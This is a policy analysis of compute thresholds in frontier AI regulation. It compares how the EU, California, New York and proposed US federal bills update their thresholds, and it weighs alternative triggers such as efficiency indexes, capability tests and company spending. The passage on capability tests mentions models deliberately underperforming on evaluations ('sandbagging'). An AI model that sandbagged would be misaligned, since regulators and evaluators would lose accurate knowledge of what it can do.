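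The threshold had not changed by early September 2026, when the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25. A change notified by the Commission after that could have taken effect by early December only if Parliament and the Council both waived their remaining time. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The worry was that the threshold would cover too many models, since tens of them were about to pass it. In July, EU legislators amended the Act themselves, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. The changes listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) do not include the compute threshold.

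The Commission may have good reason to wait before raising the threshold. A higher threshold would drop aging models such as Llama 3.1 405B, but it would also miss more of the strong models that developers now train with less compute. Keeping 10^25 after weighing both errors would be a decision rather than drift. But Article 51 doesn't require the Commission to publish such a decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose to keep the threshold or neglected to update it.

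Article 51 also sets no deadline for updates. The July amendments, by contrast, require the Commission to adopt delegated acts on certain AI-equipped products by August 2, 2027. A deadline makes it easier to sue the Commission for not acting. A 2012 EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. A government that sued over Article 51 would first have to prove that an update was necessary.

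### California gives up the power to update

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency. The board would have adopted regulations updating which models the law covered, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

This power was limited because the bill applied only to training runs that also cost more than $100 million. The board could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, but a run of that size costs about $14 million and would still have been exempt.

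When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The experts he then appointed advised policymakers to make sure they could both update the threshold numbers and replace the metrics. Early versions of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation the bill's definition of a covered developer. On September 5, 2025, legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

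The committee analysis lists the removal of the attorney general's power among several changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns", but it doesn't identify who objected to the power. It quotes a letter from the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, but they were responding to the amended bill, which no longer included the power. They complained that the bill focused on large developers even though small ones such as DeepSeek could also build risky models.

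Legislators knew the number would become outdated. The same analysis notes that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute as training becomes more efficient, and that the department may recommend definitions based on capabilities instead of compute or revenue.

The department's first recommendations under section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code are due by January 1, 2027. It must advise on whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". By that standard, a Claude model that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations should be covered, which supports a lower threshold.

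Other instructions in the section favor keeping some compute threshold. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A capability test comes too late to meet the second of these aims. The department must also align with any federal definition, as far as the law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^26, that instruction would count against recommending 10^25.

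The State of California's page tracking the department's filings, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none on August 7, 2026. The department may have filed since then.

The department has little information of its own. Its usual job is to approve and oversee the state's computer projects. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, and the basic report on a new model covers things like its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must report serious incidents involving covered models to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, but the law only encourages them to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The department will therefore have to learn what the threshold misses from voluntary statements such as McCandlish's.

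### The other American procedures

According to the analysis, New York's original RAISE Act had no clause for updating its definitions. The amended act gives general rulemaking power to a state office, but that power probably doesn't cover the compute threshold. Illinois will receive its first recommendations in 2029.

Two earlier bills in Congress would also have left the decision with legislators. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the commerce secretary recommend changes to its 10^26 definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. The autumn 2025 bill that Biometric Update described would have let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but the proposal would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Under the EU's procedure, by contrast, a proposal takes effect if legislators do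 nothing.

Only the FRONTIER Act would let a single American official change the compute threshold. That official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have to publish a proposed regulation, invite public comments and respond to them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) calls this rulemaking power "narrow".

The bill is stricter about keeping risk framework rules and assessment methods current than about updating the compute threshold. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the under secretary must review the rules for risk frameworks every year. Companies that want a license to assess the largest developers must explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and they lose the license if those methods become obsolete. The compute threshold needs a review only every two years. Over two years, the compute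 needed for a capability falls ninefold if efficiency triples each year, or a hundredfold if it rises tenfold each year.

| Law or bill | Who proposes a new number | What must happen next | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | Takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects | Still 10^25 in early September 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Board of Frontier Models | Board adopts a regulation | Vetoed in 2024 |
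| California SB 53, earlier draft | Attorney general | Attorney general adopts a regulation | Power removed in September 2025 |
| California SB 53, as passed | Department of Technology | Legislature passes a bill | First report due January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody in particular | Legislature passes a bill | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency | Legislature passes a bill | First report due January 1, 2029 |
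| 2025 bill on testing by the Energy Department | Energy secretary | Congress passes a joint resolution | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Under secretary of commerce | Under secretary adopts a regulation, upward only | In committee in September 2026 |

### Speed, expertise and confidential data

The usual argument for delegation is that agencies act faster than legislatures. They probably do act faster than Congress, which took 24 years to raise the merger threshold. The advantage is less clear in California, where SB 53 took effect less than a year after its introduction in January 2025. If the Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold by January 2027 and legislators accept it that year, the change would normally apply from January 2028.

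A federal agency might not be much quicker. Suppose the under secretary allows 60 days for comments and White House officials spend the permitted 90 days reviewing the final text. With the bill's 180-day wait, the process takes eleven months, not counting time to draft the rule or answer comments. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about eightfold over that period. If the agency used current data, its number would be outdated by the time it took effect, as happened with the export limits on computers in 2000. It would do better to base the number on the compute it expects the capability to need on that date.

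The Commerce Department was even slower and never finished its reporting rule under the 2023 executive order. But an agency can start work without a legislative majority and can revise a rule while the legislature is busy with other matters.

An agency can also hire people to study training methods full time, and companies may show it information that they would not publish. The EU has an advantage in getting this information. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used, including for models well below 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission could use these powers to find out how well models trained with 10^24 operations perform. Under American laws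 that impose no duties below 10^26, an agency gets information about models it may not need to cover, but not about the ones the threshold misses.

### Conversion instead of drift

On Hacker's grid, delegation makes a law easier to adapt but also easier to redirect. An administration that feared losing an AI race could raise a 10^26 threshold to 10^28, above the largest known runs, and exempt every developer. Its successor could lower it to 10^24 and cover many companies that are not considered leading. Both changes would be conversion, made without a vote by the legislature.

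Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so they need to know which rules will apply when the model is finished. Bertuzzi describes the EU threshold as a test of how far a regulator can adapt a rule while keeping it predictable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would apply only to duties that arise after that threshold takes effect, which partly meets the need for predictability.

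Informal government action is even less predictable. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the June export restrictions on Anthropic's models, which officials lifted within weeks after private negotiations. Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over AI and the markets around it. The agency could still change its policy after an election, but it would have to publish its rules and defend them in court.

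Regulatory capture is another risk. AI companies' own researchers know more about training methods than anyone outside, so regulators will depend on the companies for evidence. A company could recommend a threshold that excludes its own models and give sound technical reasons for it. The last big increase in the export limits on computers also began with a letter from an industry group.

Agencies can also do nothing, as the Treasury did with the cash threshold for more than fifty years. Delegation then produces the drift it was meant to prevent, and legislators can say that the matter is no longer their responsibility. The newsletter writer thezvi similarly argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that if the under secretary had no interest in enforcing the FRONTIER Act, nobody else could, because the bill would also preempt the states.

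Lack of staff can have the same effect, because an office busy with urgent incident reports is unlikely to spend time updating a compute threshold. The European unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary's office in its definitions section and gives it no budget or special hiring powers. Within 180 days, the office would have to write rules for risk frameworks, verification organizations and modified models. The earlier draft from June, by contrast, authorized $100 million a year for an existing federal center, whose tasks would have included evaluating AI systems and monitoring progress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

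Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded it, so they worry that a later change in the threshold could leave them with duties they cannot meet. According to thezvi, the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but condemned it because "the regulator could move the thresholds". The bill's text doesn't support that fear, because the under secretary can only raise the thresholds, which can only release developers from duties. The fear is reasonable where a regulator can move thresholds in both directions, as in the EU. thezvi doubts that any bill could satisfy these critics, because a law that guaranteed the release of every open model could not also prevent catastrophic misuse of one.

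Large closed developers similarly worry that an administration might try to hurt one of them. Changing a general compute threshold would be a poor way to do this, because the new number would apply to every developer. Emergency orders and secret capability tests are easier to aim at one company.

### Legal limits in the United States

Congress can't copy the EU's objection procedure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without sending the measure to the president. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both houses can vote by simple majority to overturn a new regulation, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own officials' rules, so Congress mostly uses this power just after a new president takes office. Once a rule is overturned,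 the Act also bars the agency from adopting a substantially similar one unless Congress authorizes it. If Congress overturned a rule lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, the agency might lose the power to make that cut again.

The *nondelegation doctrine* limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), which upheld a law letting the president raise or lower tariff rates by up to half to offset differences in production costs. Letting an official adjust a compute threshold within set bounds would be much like that. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld, by six votes to three, a law that lets an agency set how much telephone companies pay into a subsidy fund. The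 FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, which should be enough guidance under current law.

The *major questions doctrine* requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to a plan for moving electricity generation away from coal. A law that explicitly lets an agency change a compute threshold should satisfy the doctrine. Relying on an older law is riskier. The 2023 executive order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote to secure military supplies. A permanent safety regime based on that act would have invited a challenge. Even an explicit power might not satisfy the doctrine if an agency used it to regulate thousands of small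 companies that Congress had never discussed.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear federal statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. But if Congress has expressly left a decision to an agency, judges still respect that choice and check that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly.

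The ruling therefore matters less for the number than for the terms used to apply it. The number, 10^26, is clear, and the FRONTIER Act expressly lets the under secretary raise it and write the criteria for a "substantial modification". But the Act's rulemaking section does not expressly let the under secretary decide whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the total. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted any reasonable answer from the agency. Now a judge would choose the best reading, and developers might wait years for a final answer.

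Federal agencies must also respond to significant public comments and give reasons when they change course, and courts can set aside a rule if the agency fails to do so. This slows updates, but it also makes it harder for each administration to reverse the last one's rules arbitrarily. After *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company generally has six years to sue from the date a rule first harms it, rather than from the date the rule was issued. A start-up that first passed the threshold in 2035 could therefore challenge a regulation from 2028.

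State courts apply their own rules to state agencies. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after the legislature failed to agree on any. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators. New York's new AI office would face a simpler objection if it applied the law to models trained with 10^25 operations, because the statute sets the threshold at 10^26.

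### Putting limits on the agency

Much of the case against delegation concerns unlimited discretion, which a legislature does not have to grant. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, suggest that a compute threshold could clarify laws that refer only to "advanced systems" or to systems with dangerous capabilities. A legislature could apply this idea by describing in words which models the statute is meant to cover and having the agency maintain a compute threshold that identifies them.

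The wording of a law's criterion determines whether an agency should raise or lower the threshold. Suppose that by 2029 a developer can train a model that helps a novice make a pathogen with only 10^24 operations, while the largest runs use 10^28. Under the FRONTIER Act's criterion of catastrophic risk, the right threshold would be below 10^24, although the bill would not allow one that low. California's criterion, which refers to the frontier of development, would leave that model out, and the EU's, which refers to the state of the art, might justify raising the threshold. An agency given all three criteria could justify almost any threshold.

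A legislature can also set a floor and a ceiling for the agency's threshold. If the agency had to keep the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, a developer training with 10^24 would know that the agency could not extend the law to it. A revenue condition that only the legislature can change would also protect small developers. But a floor eventually goes out of date, as a fixed threshold does. The $100 million cost condition in SB 1047 would have prevented any useful cut to the compute threshold from the start.

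A statute could also limit the size of each change, as the 1922 tariff law did. If an agency could cut the threshold by no more than two-thirds a year, it could keep up with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, but it would fall behind a tenfold gain. After two years of the largest permitted cuts, a threshold of 10^26 operations would be about 1.1 × 10^25, while a capability that first took 10^26 operations would need only 10^24.

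Deadlines and published reasons are the best protection against neglect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to publish reasons even for leaving the threshold unchanged. But the review only has to cover whether an increase is warranted, so an official could complete it properly without considering whether the threshold is too high. A better clause would require a yearly decision to raise, lower or keep the threshold, along with an estimate of how many strong models fall below it. To make that estimate, the agency would need the power to ask developers of models below the threshold for compute totals and test results.

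If the agency missed such a deadline, a federal court could order it to decide but could not tell it which number to choose. An understaffed agency might comply by issuing a few paragraphs that kept the old threshold, and anyone challenging that decision would have to show that the agency's reasons were inadequate.

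## Could a law adjust itself, or use a different trigger?

A deadline can make an agency decide, but it can't ensure a good decision, so some designs leave the agency less to decide. A law could adjust its own threshold by a formula, or it could base duties on something other than training compute, such as a model's test results or a company's budget.

Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, which governs the yearly review under SB 53, sets out three tests for a trigger: whether developers can know in advance that the law applies to them, whether they can work this out easily, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The review also covers the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the Department of Technology could recommend a trigger based on companies instead of models. Policy drift adds a fourth test, whether the trigger stays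 effective if legislators don't update it for several years. A fixed compute threshold does fairly well on the first three tests but badly on the fourth.

### Dividing the threshold by an efficiency index

The merger threshold rises each year with national output, and a compute threshold could fall each year as algorithmic efficiency improves. Suppose an official body published an efficiency index that stood at 1 when the law took effect and tripled whenever efficiency tripled. The threshold in any later year would be

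threshold = 10^26 / index.

The table shows the result for a law that takes effect at the start of 2027, using two central estimates of the yearly gain.

| Start of year | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, one estimate gives a threshold eight times higher than the other. At the chip price used earlier, $2 an hour, a run at the 2030 threshold would cost about $5 million on the slower index, which many start-ups could afford, and about $640,000 on the faster one, which a university department could afford.

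Heim and Koessler suggest that a good measure, built from an agreed set of benchmarks, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Until an official measure exists, a legislature would have to adopt a private institute's estimate, and companies would contest every choice of benchmark because each choice would change which companies have to comply.

Even an accurate index would bring more small developers under the law every year. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model now takes less compute, and to raise it, because poorer developers can now build such models and would have to bear the costs of compliance. Exempting small companies would spare them those costs but leave any dangerous models they build outside the law.

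A legislature could soften the effect of the index by dividing the threshold by its square root instead. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold need not fall faster than efficiency improves and may be able to fall more slowly, because society may also get better at coping with a given AI capability. With the square root, the threshold in 2030 would be 1.9 × 10^25 on the slower estimate and 6.8 × 10^24 on the faster one, less than a threefold difference. There is no evidence that the square root is the right discount, so this would be a political compromise. A floor on the threshold would also help, because experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small runs gain less from new methods than large ones.

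The timing of updates is easier to fix. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year and the threshold were updated annually, it would be six times too high just before each update. Quarterly updates would cut that to about 1.6 times. The law could apply the threshold in force when a training run began, so that developers could plan.

Legislators can also override a formula they dislike. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that limited what Medicare paid doctors. When the formula began to require large cuts, doctors objected, and Congress passed 17 temporary laws to suspend the cuts before repealing the formula in 2015. An index that brought thousands of software companies under an AI law would face similar pressure.

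Instead of indexing the threshold, a law could apply it to each model's effective compute. This would help where one developer is far more efficient than another, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. But a developer can measure effective compute only after training, and publishing the figure could reveal trade secrets. The result also depends on which performance test the law uses. Heim and Koessler called the idea highly promising but advised regulators not to use it yet.

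### A share of the largest training run

A relative threshold would cover any model trained with at least a set share of the compute used in the largest known training run, so the law would not need a measure of algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold equal to the largest run, which would cover only models that go beyond the frontier, and one ten times lower, which would also cover models at the frontier.

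If the largest runs now use about 10^27 operations, as Sacks says, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^26, the figure already in American law. If those runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, the threshold would be 4.5 × 10^26 after one year and about 2 × 10^27 after two. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that the number of newly covered models would stay fairly steady.

A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would suit a law meant to give early warning about the most advanced models, but not one meant to cover every model with a dangerous ability, because such models would drop out of coverage as the threshold rose. It could also miss strong models trained efficiently. A tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute is between 3 and 5 × 10^25 operations, so in February 2025 the law might not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an equally strong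 model that used about 3 × 10^25. One company's inefficient run could therefore release a more efficient competitor from its duties. Basing the threshold on the tenth-largest run would prevent a single outlier from setting it, but would not help if the whole industry became less efficient than one developer.

A developer also can't know its rivals' compute before it starts training, since most companies keep the figures secret. An agency could collect the totals in confidence and publish a single number each January. Outsiders would have to trust the agency's calculation, and the agency might be unable to get the figures for a large run in China.

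### The AI Diffusion Rule's moving limit

The US government has already written one threshold that adjusts automatically. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an export rule that required a license to send the weights of certain AI models abroad. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting both pre-training and later training. It did not apply to published weights, because US export law does not restrict published technology.

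The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The limit was therefore

limit = the larger of 10^26 and the compute of the most advanced open-weight model.

If someone published a leading model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit would rise to that figure without any action by the bureau. A second limit covered closed models that a company built from an open one. They needed a license if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute of the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Both limits would therefore start to rise once the most advanced open-weight model passed 10^26 operations.

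Neither limit moved. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, had used less than half the compute needed to trigger a change. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials objected to the rule's burden on companies and its ranking of countries, not to the moving limit. The archive AGORA lists BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) as defunct.

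Law firms summarized the rule's comparison differently. ArentFox Schiff referred to models trained with fewer operations, while Thompson Hine (2025) referred to closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The difference matters because open-weight developers such as DeepSeek get strong results from little compute. If a closed model used 2 × 10^26 operations and an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 outperformed it, the closed model would still need a license if the rule compared operations, but not if it compared power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that open models trailed the most advanced ones by about three months on average, so under the second reading a typical license requirement would not last long. Companies unsure of their position could ask the bureau to classify a model, which suggests that the comparison was not simple.

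The moving limit made sense for export control, since withholding something that anyone can download achieves little. But safety duties, such as testing a model and reporting its accidents, are useful even if a similar model is freely available. If an AI safety law copied the formula, a company that published a dangerous model would release every developer of a weaker one from these duties. And because some of the strongest open models come from China, Chinese companies could end up setting the scope of an American law.

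### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger would apply when a model passes a test, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. Like the cyber tests in Executive Order 14409, it does not weaken as algorithms improve. But Heim and Koessler expected capability tests to need updating about as often as compute thresholds, because the harm an ability can do also depends on attackers, defenses and how well society has adapted.

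Defenders of compute thresholds point out that a trigger based on a model's capabilities could take effect too late. Forecasts of what a planned model will be able to do are unreliable, so a developer would not learn that the law applied until the model was partly or fully trained. By then, the period when protecting its weights and watching its behavior might have mattered most would have passed. Testing at intervals during training would help, but the law would need another trigger to decide which developers have to test.

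The results are also easy to get wrong. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and testers can miss abilities that the model has. A company could choose easy tests, and a model could do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can train a copy of the model on the test tasks to bring out what it can do, but most regulators lack the access and skill to do this.

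The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new legal duties. Such a trigger could leave the public less informed, because it relies on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks. A law can reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to run the tests, regardless of the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan are also open to a cautious trigger when a model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability.

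Outsiders can check a capability trigger only if they can see the test. Executive Order 14409 relies on classified tests. Its review framework was finished in August 2026, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House does not plan to publish it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, wrote that officials had told companies that open-weight models were exempt for now but might be added. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Governments have reasons to keep some tests secret, since a public list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But they could still publish which fields they test and what score triggers a review.

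### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to large AI developers. In their sample text, a covered developer is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, where regulators supervise banks and insurers as institutions because products change quickly and a failure in one part of a firm can make the rest unsafe. Drug regulators approve products one at a time, but a drug doesn't change after it ships.

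A spending trigger avoids several disputes over what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether a developer should count compute twice when it repeats part of a failed run, what to count if models keep learning after release, and whether a small model should be covered because a larger, covered model designed its architecture. The law would not have to define a "new model" either, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on whatever it was training, storing or using. The company could also have duties that a count of operations would not trigger, such as protecting secret algorithms or screening employees.

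An entity trigger would close the gap that McCandlish described, since a company with a large enough research budget would be covered even if all its models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers would know their status before training, and auditors could check it. But private companies publish little about their spending, and a company like Google would have to separate what it spends on general-purpose AI from its other research.

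A company might divide its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few leading developers that the maneuver would be obvious.

They take a second objection more seriously, which is that once a dangerous ability is cheap, developers far below the spending threshold can build it. A company that spends $100 million a year on AI and puts half of it into one training run could buy about 3.6 × 10^25 operations at the chip prices used above. An ability that first took 10^27 operations would be within its reach after about three years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or after about 17 months if it falls tenfold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For the others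 they suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and they admit they have no very good answer.

The dollar figure would also age, like the revenue condition in Anthropic's framework, but more slowly than a compute threshold.

### Lists of designated models or companies

A list is the simplest trigger to apply, because developers only have to check whether they or their models are on it. The EU already supplements its compute threshold with designation. A list of companies lasts longer than a list of models, which works poorly alone because developers release new models every few months and the list can't include one that nobody has trained yet.

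A law that regulates only listed developers leaves a new one unregulated until somebody adds it to the list. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate large financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated four in 2013 and 2014. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to cancel its designation in 2016, the council released the other three, and by October 2018 the list was empty.

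An official could also use a list to punish a disfavored company or spare a favored one. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal reduce that danger, but they slow each decision, and a court can use them to overturn it, as happened in MetLife's case.

### Using two triggers at once

A law with two triggers can cover companies that meet both or companies that meet at least one. Suppose the triggers are a training run above 10^26 operations and AI spending above $1 billion a year. A rich company whose models all use 5 × 10^25 operations meets only the spending trigger, and a small company with a run of 2 × 10^26 meets only the compute trigger. The law covers both companies if one trigger is enough, but neither if it requires both triggers.

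Requiring developers to meet both conditions protects small ones, but coverage shrinks whenever either condition stops working, as the $100 million cost condition in SB 1047 eventually would have. Requiring only one condition keeps the largest companies covered when algorithms improve. But as chips get cheaper, it also covers more small companies with large training runs, which burdens them unless their duties are light. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, covering a developer once it has trained a single model with 10^26 operations or with at least $100 million of compute. Both approaches miss small, efficient developers that meet neither condition.

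Heim and Koessler would also combine compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. User numbers are easy to count but unknown before release, and Heim and Koessler considered them among the measures that would need updating most often.

### Expiry dates and required votes

A threshold drifts because the old number stays in force if nobody acts, and an expiry date changes that default. If the whole law expires, opponents only have to wait, as they did with the federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and did not renew. An expiry date can also force a useful revision. When a section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was due to lapse in 2015, Congress ended that practice as a condition of renewing the section. Five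 years later, legislators failed to agree on another renewal and the section lapsed.

A safer option would be to let only the number expire and to choose its replacement in advance. A statute could set the threshold at 10^26 until the end of 2028 and at 10^25 afterward, unless the legislature chose another figure. Companies that preferred 10^26 would have to win a vote to keep it. If efficiency rises between threefold and tenfold a year, a tenfold cut would be needed about every one to two years to keep pace. The replacement would be a guess made years ahead, and companies would fight the clause when legislators first proposed it. But leaving 10^26 in place indefinitely is also a guess, and estimates of algorithmic progress suggest it is a worse one for a law aimed at particular dangers.

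A required vote works only if the threshold also changes when legislators pass nothing. Under a 1990 law on closing military bases, a commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, which it never did. Members could vote against the closures without stopping them. If a law only required a yearly vote on lowering the threshold, the old number would stay whenever the vote failed. The vote would still put each member's position on record, which drift normally lets legislators avoid. But a legislature can waive its own procedural rules, and a later legislature can repeal the requirement.

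### How the designs compare

The ratings assume that no legislator or agency steps in to correct the design after it takes effect.

| Design | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it resist drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Mostly; counting rules differ | Partly, through chip and cloud records | No |
| Threshold divided by an efficiency index | Yes, if the starting date of a run fixes the figure | Yes for developers; the index itself is hard to build | Partly; no official index exists | Yes, if the index is accurate |
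| Share of the largest run | Only if an agency publishes the figure | Yes, once published | Poorly, while totals stay secret | Yes for the frontier; no for a fixed danger |
| AI Diffusion Rule's limit | Partly; a new open model can move it | No, if it compares power | Partly | No; it only rises |
| Tested capabilities | No | No | Only with access to the model and the tests | Mostly; tests need updating |
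| Company's AI spending | Yes | Mostly; AI research needs a definition | Through audits | Partly; it ages slowly but misses cheap dangerous models |
| Designated list | For companies, yes; for models, no | Yes | Yes, if published | No |
| Compute or spending, whichever applies | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly; it keeps large developers covered |
| Number that expires, with a lower replacement | Yes, if the starting date of a run fixes the figure | Yes | Partly, as for a fixed threshold | Partly; the replacement is a guess |
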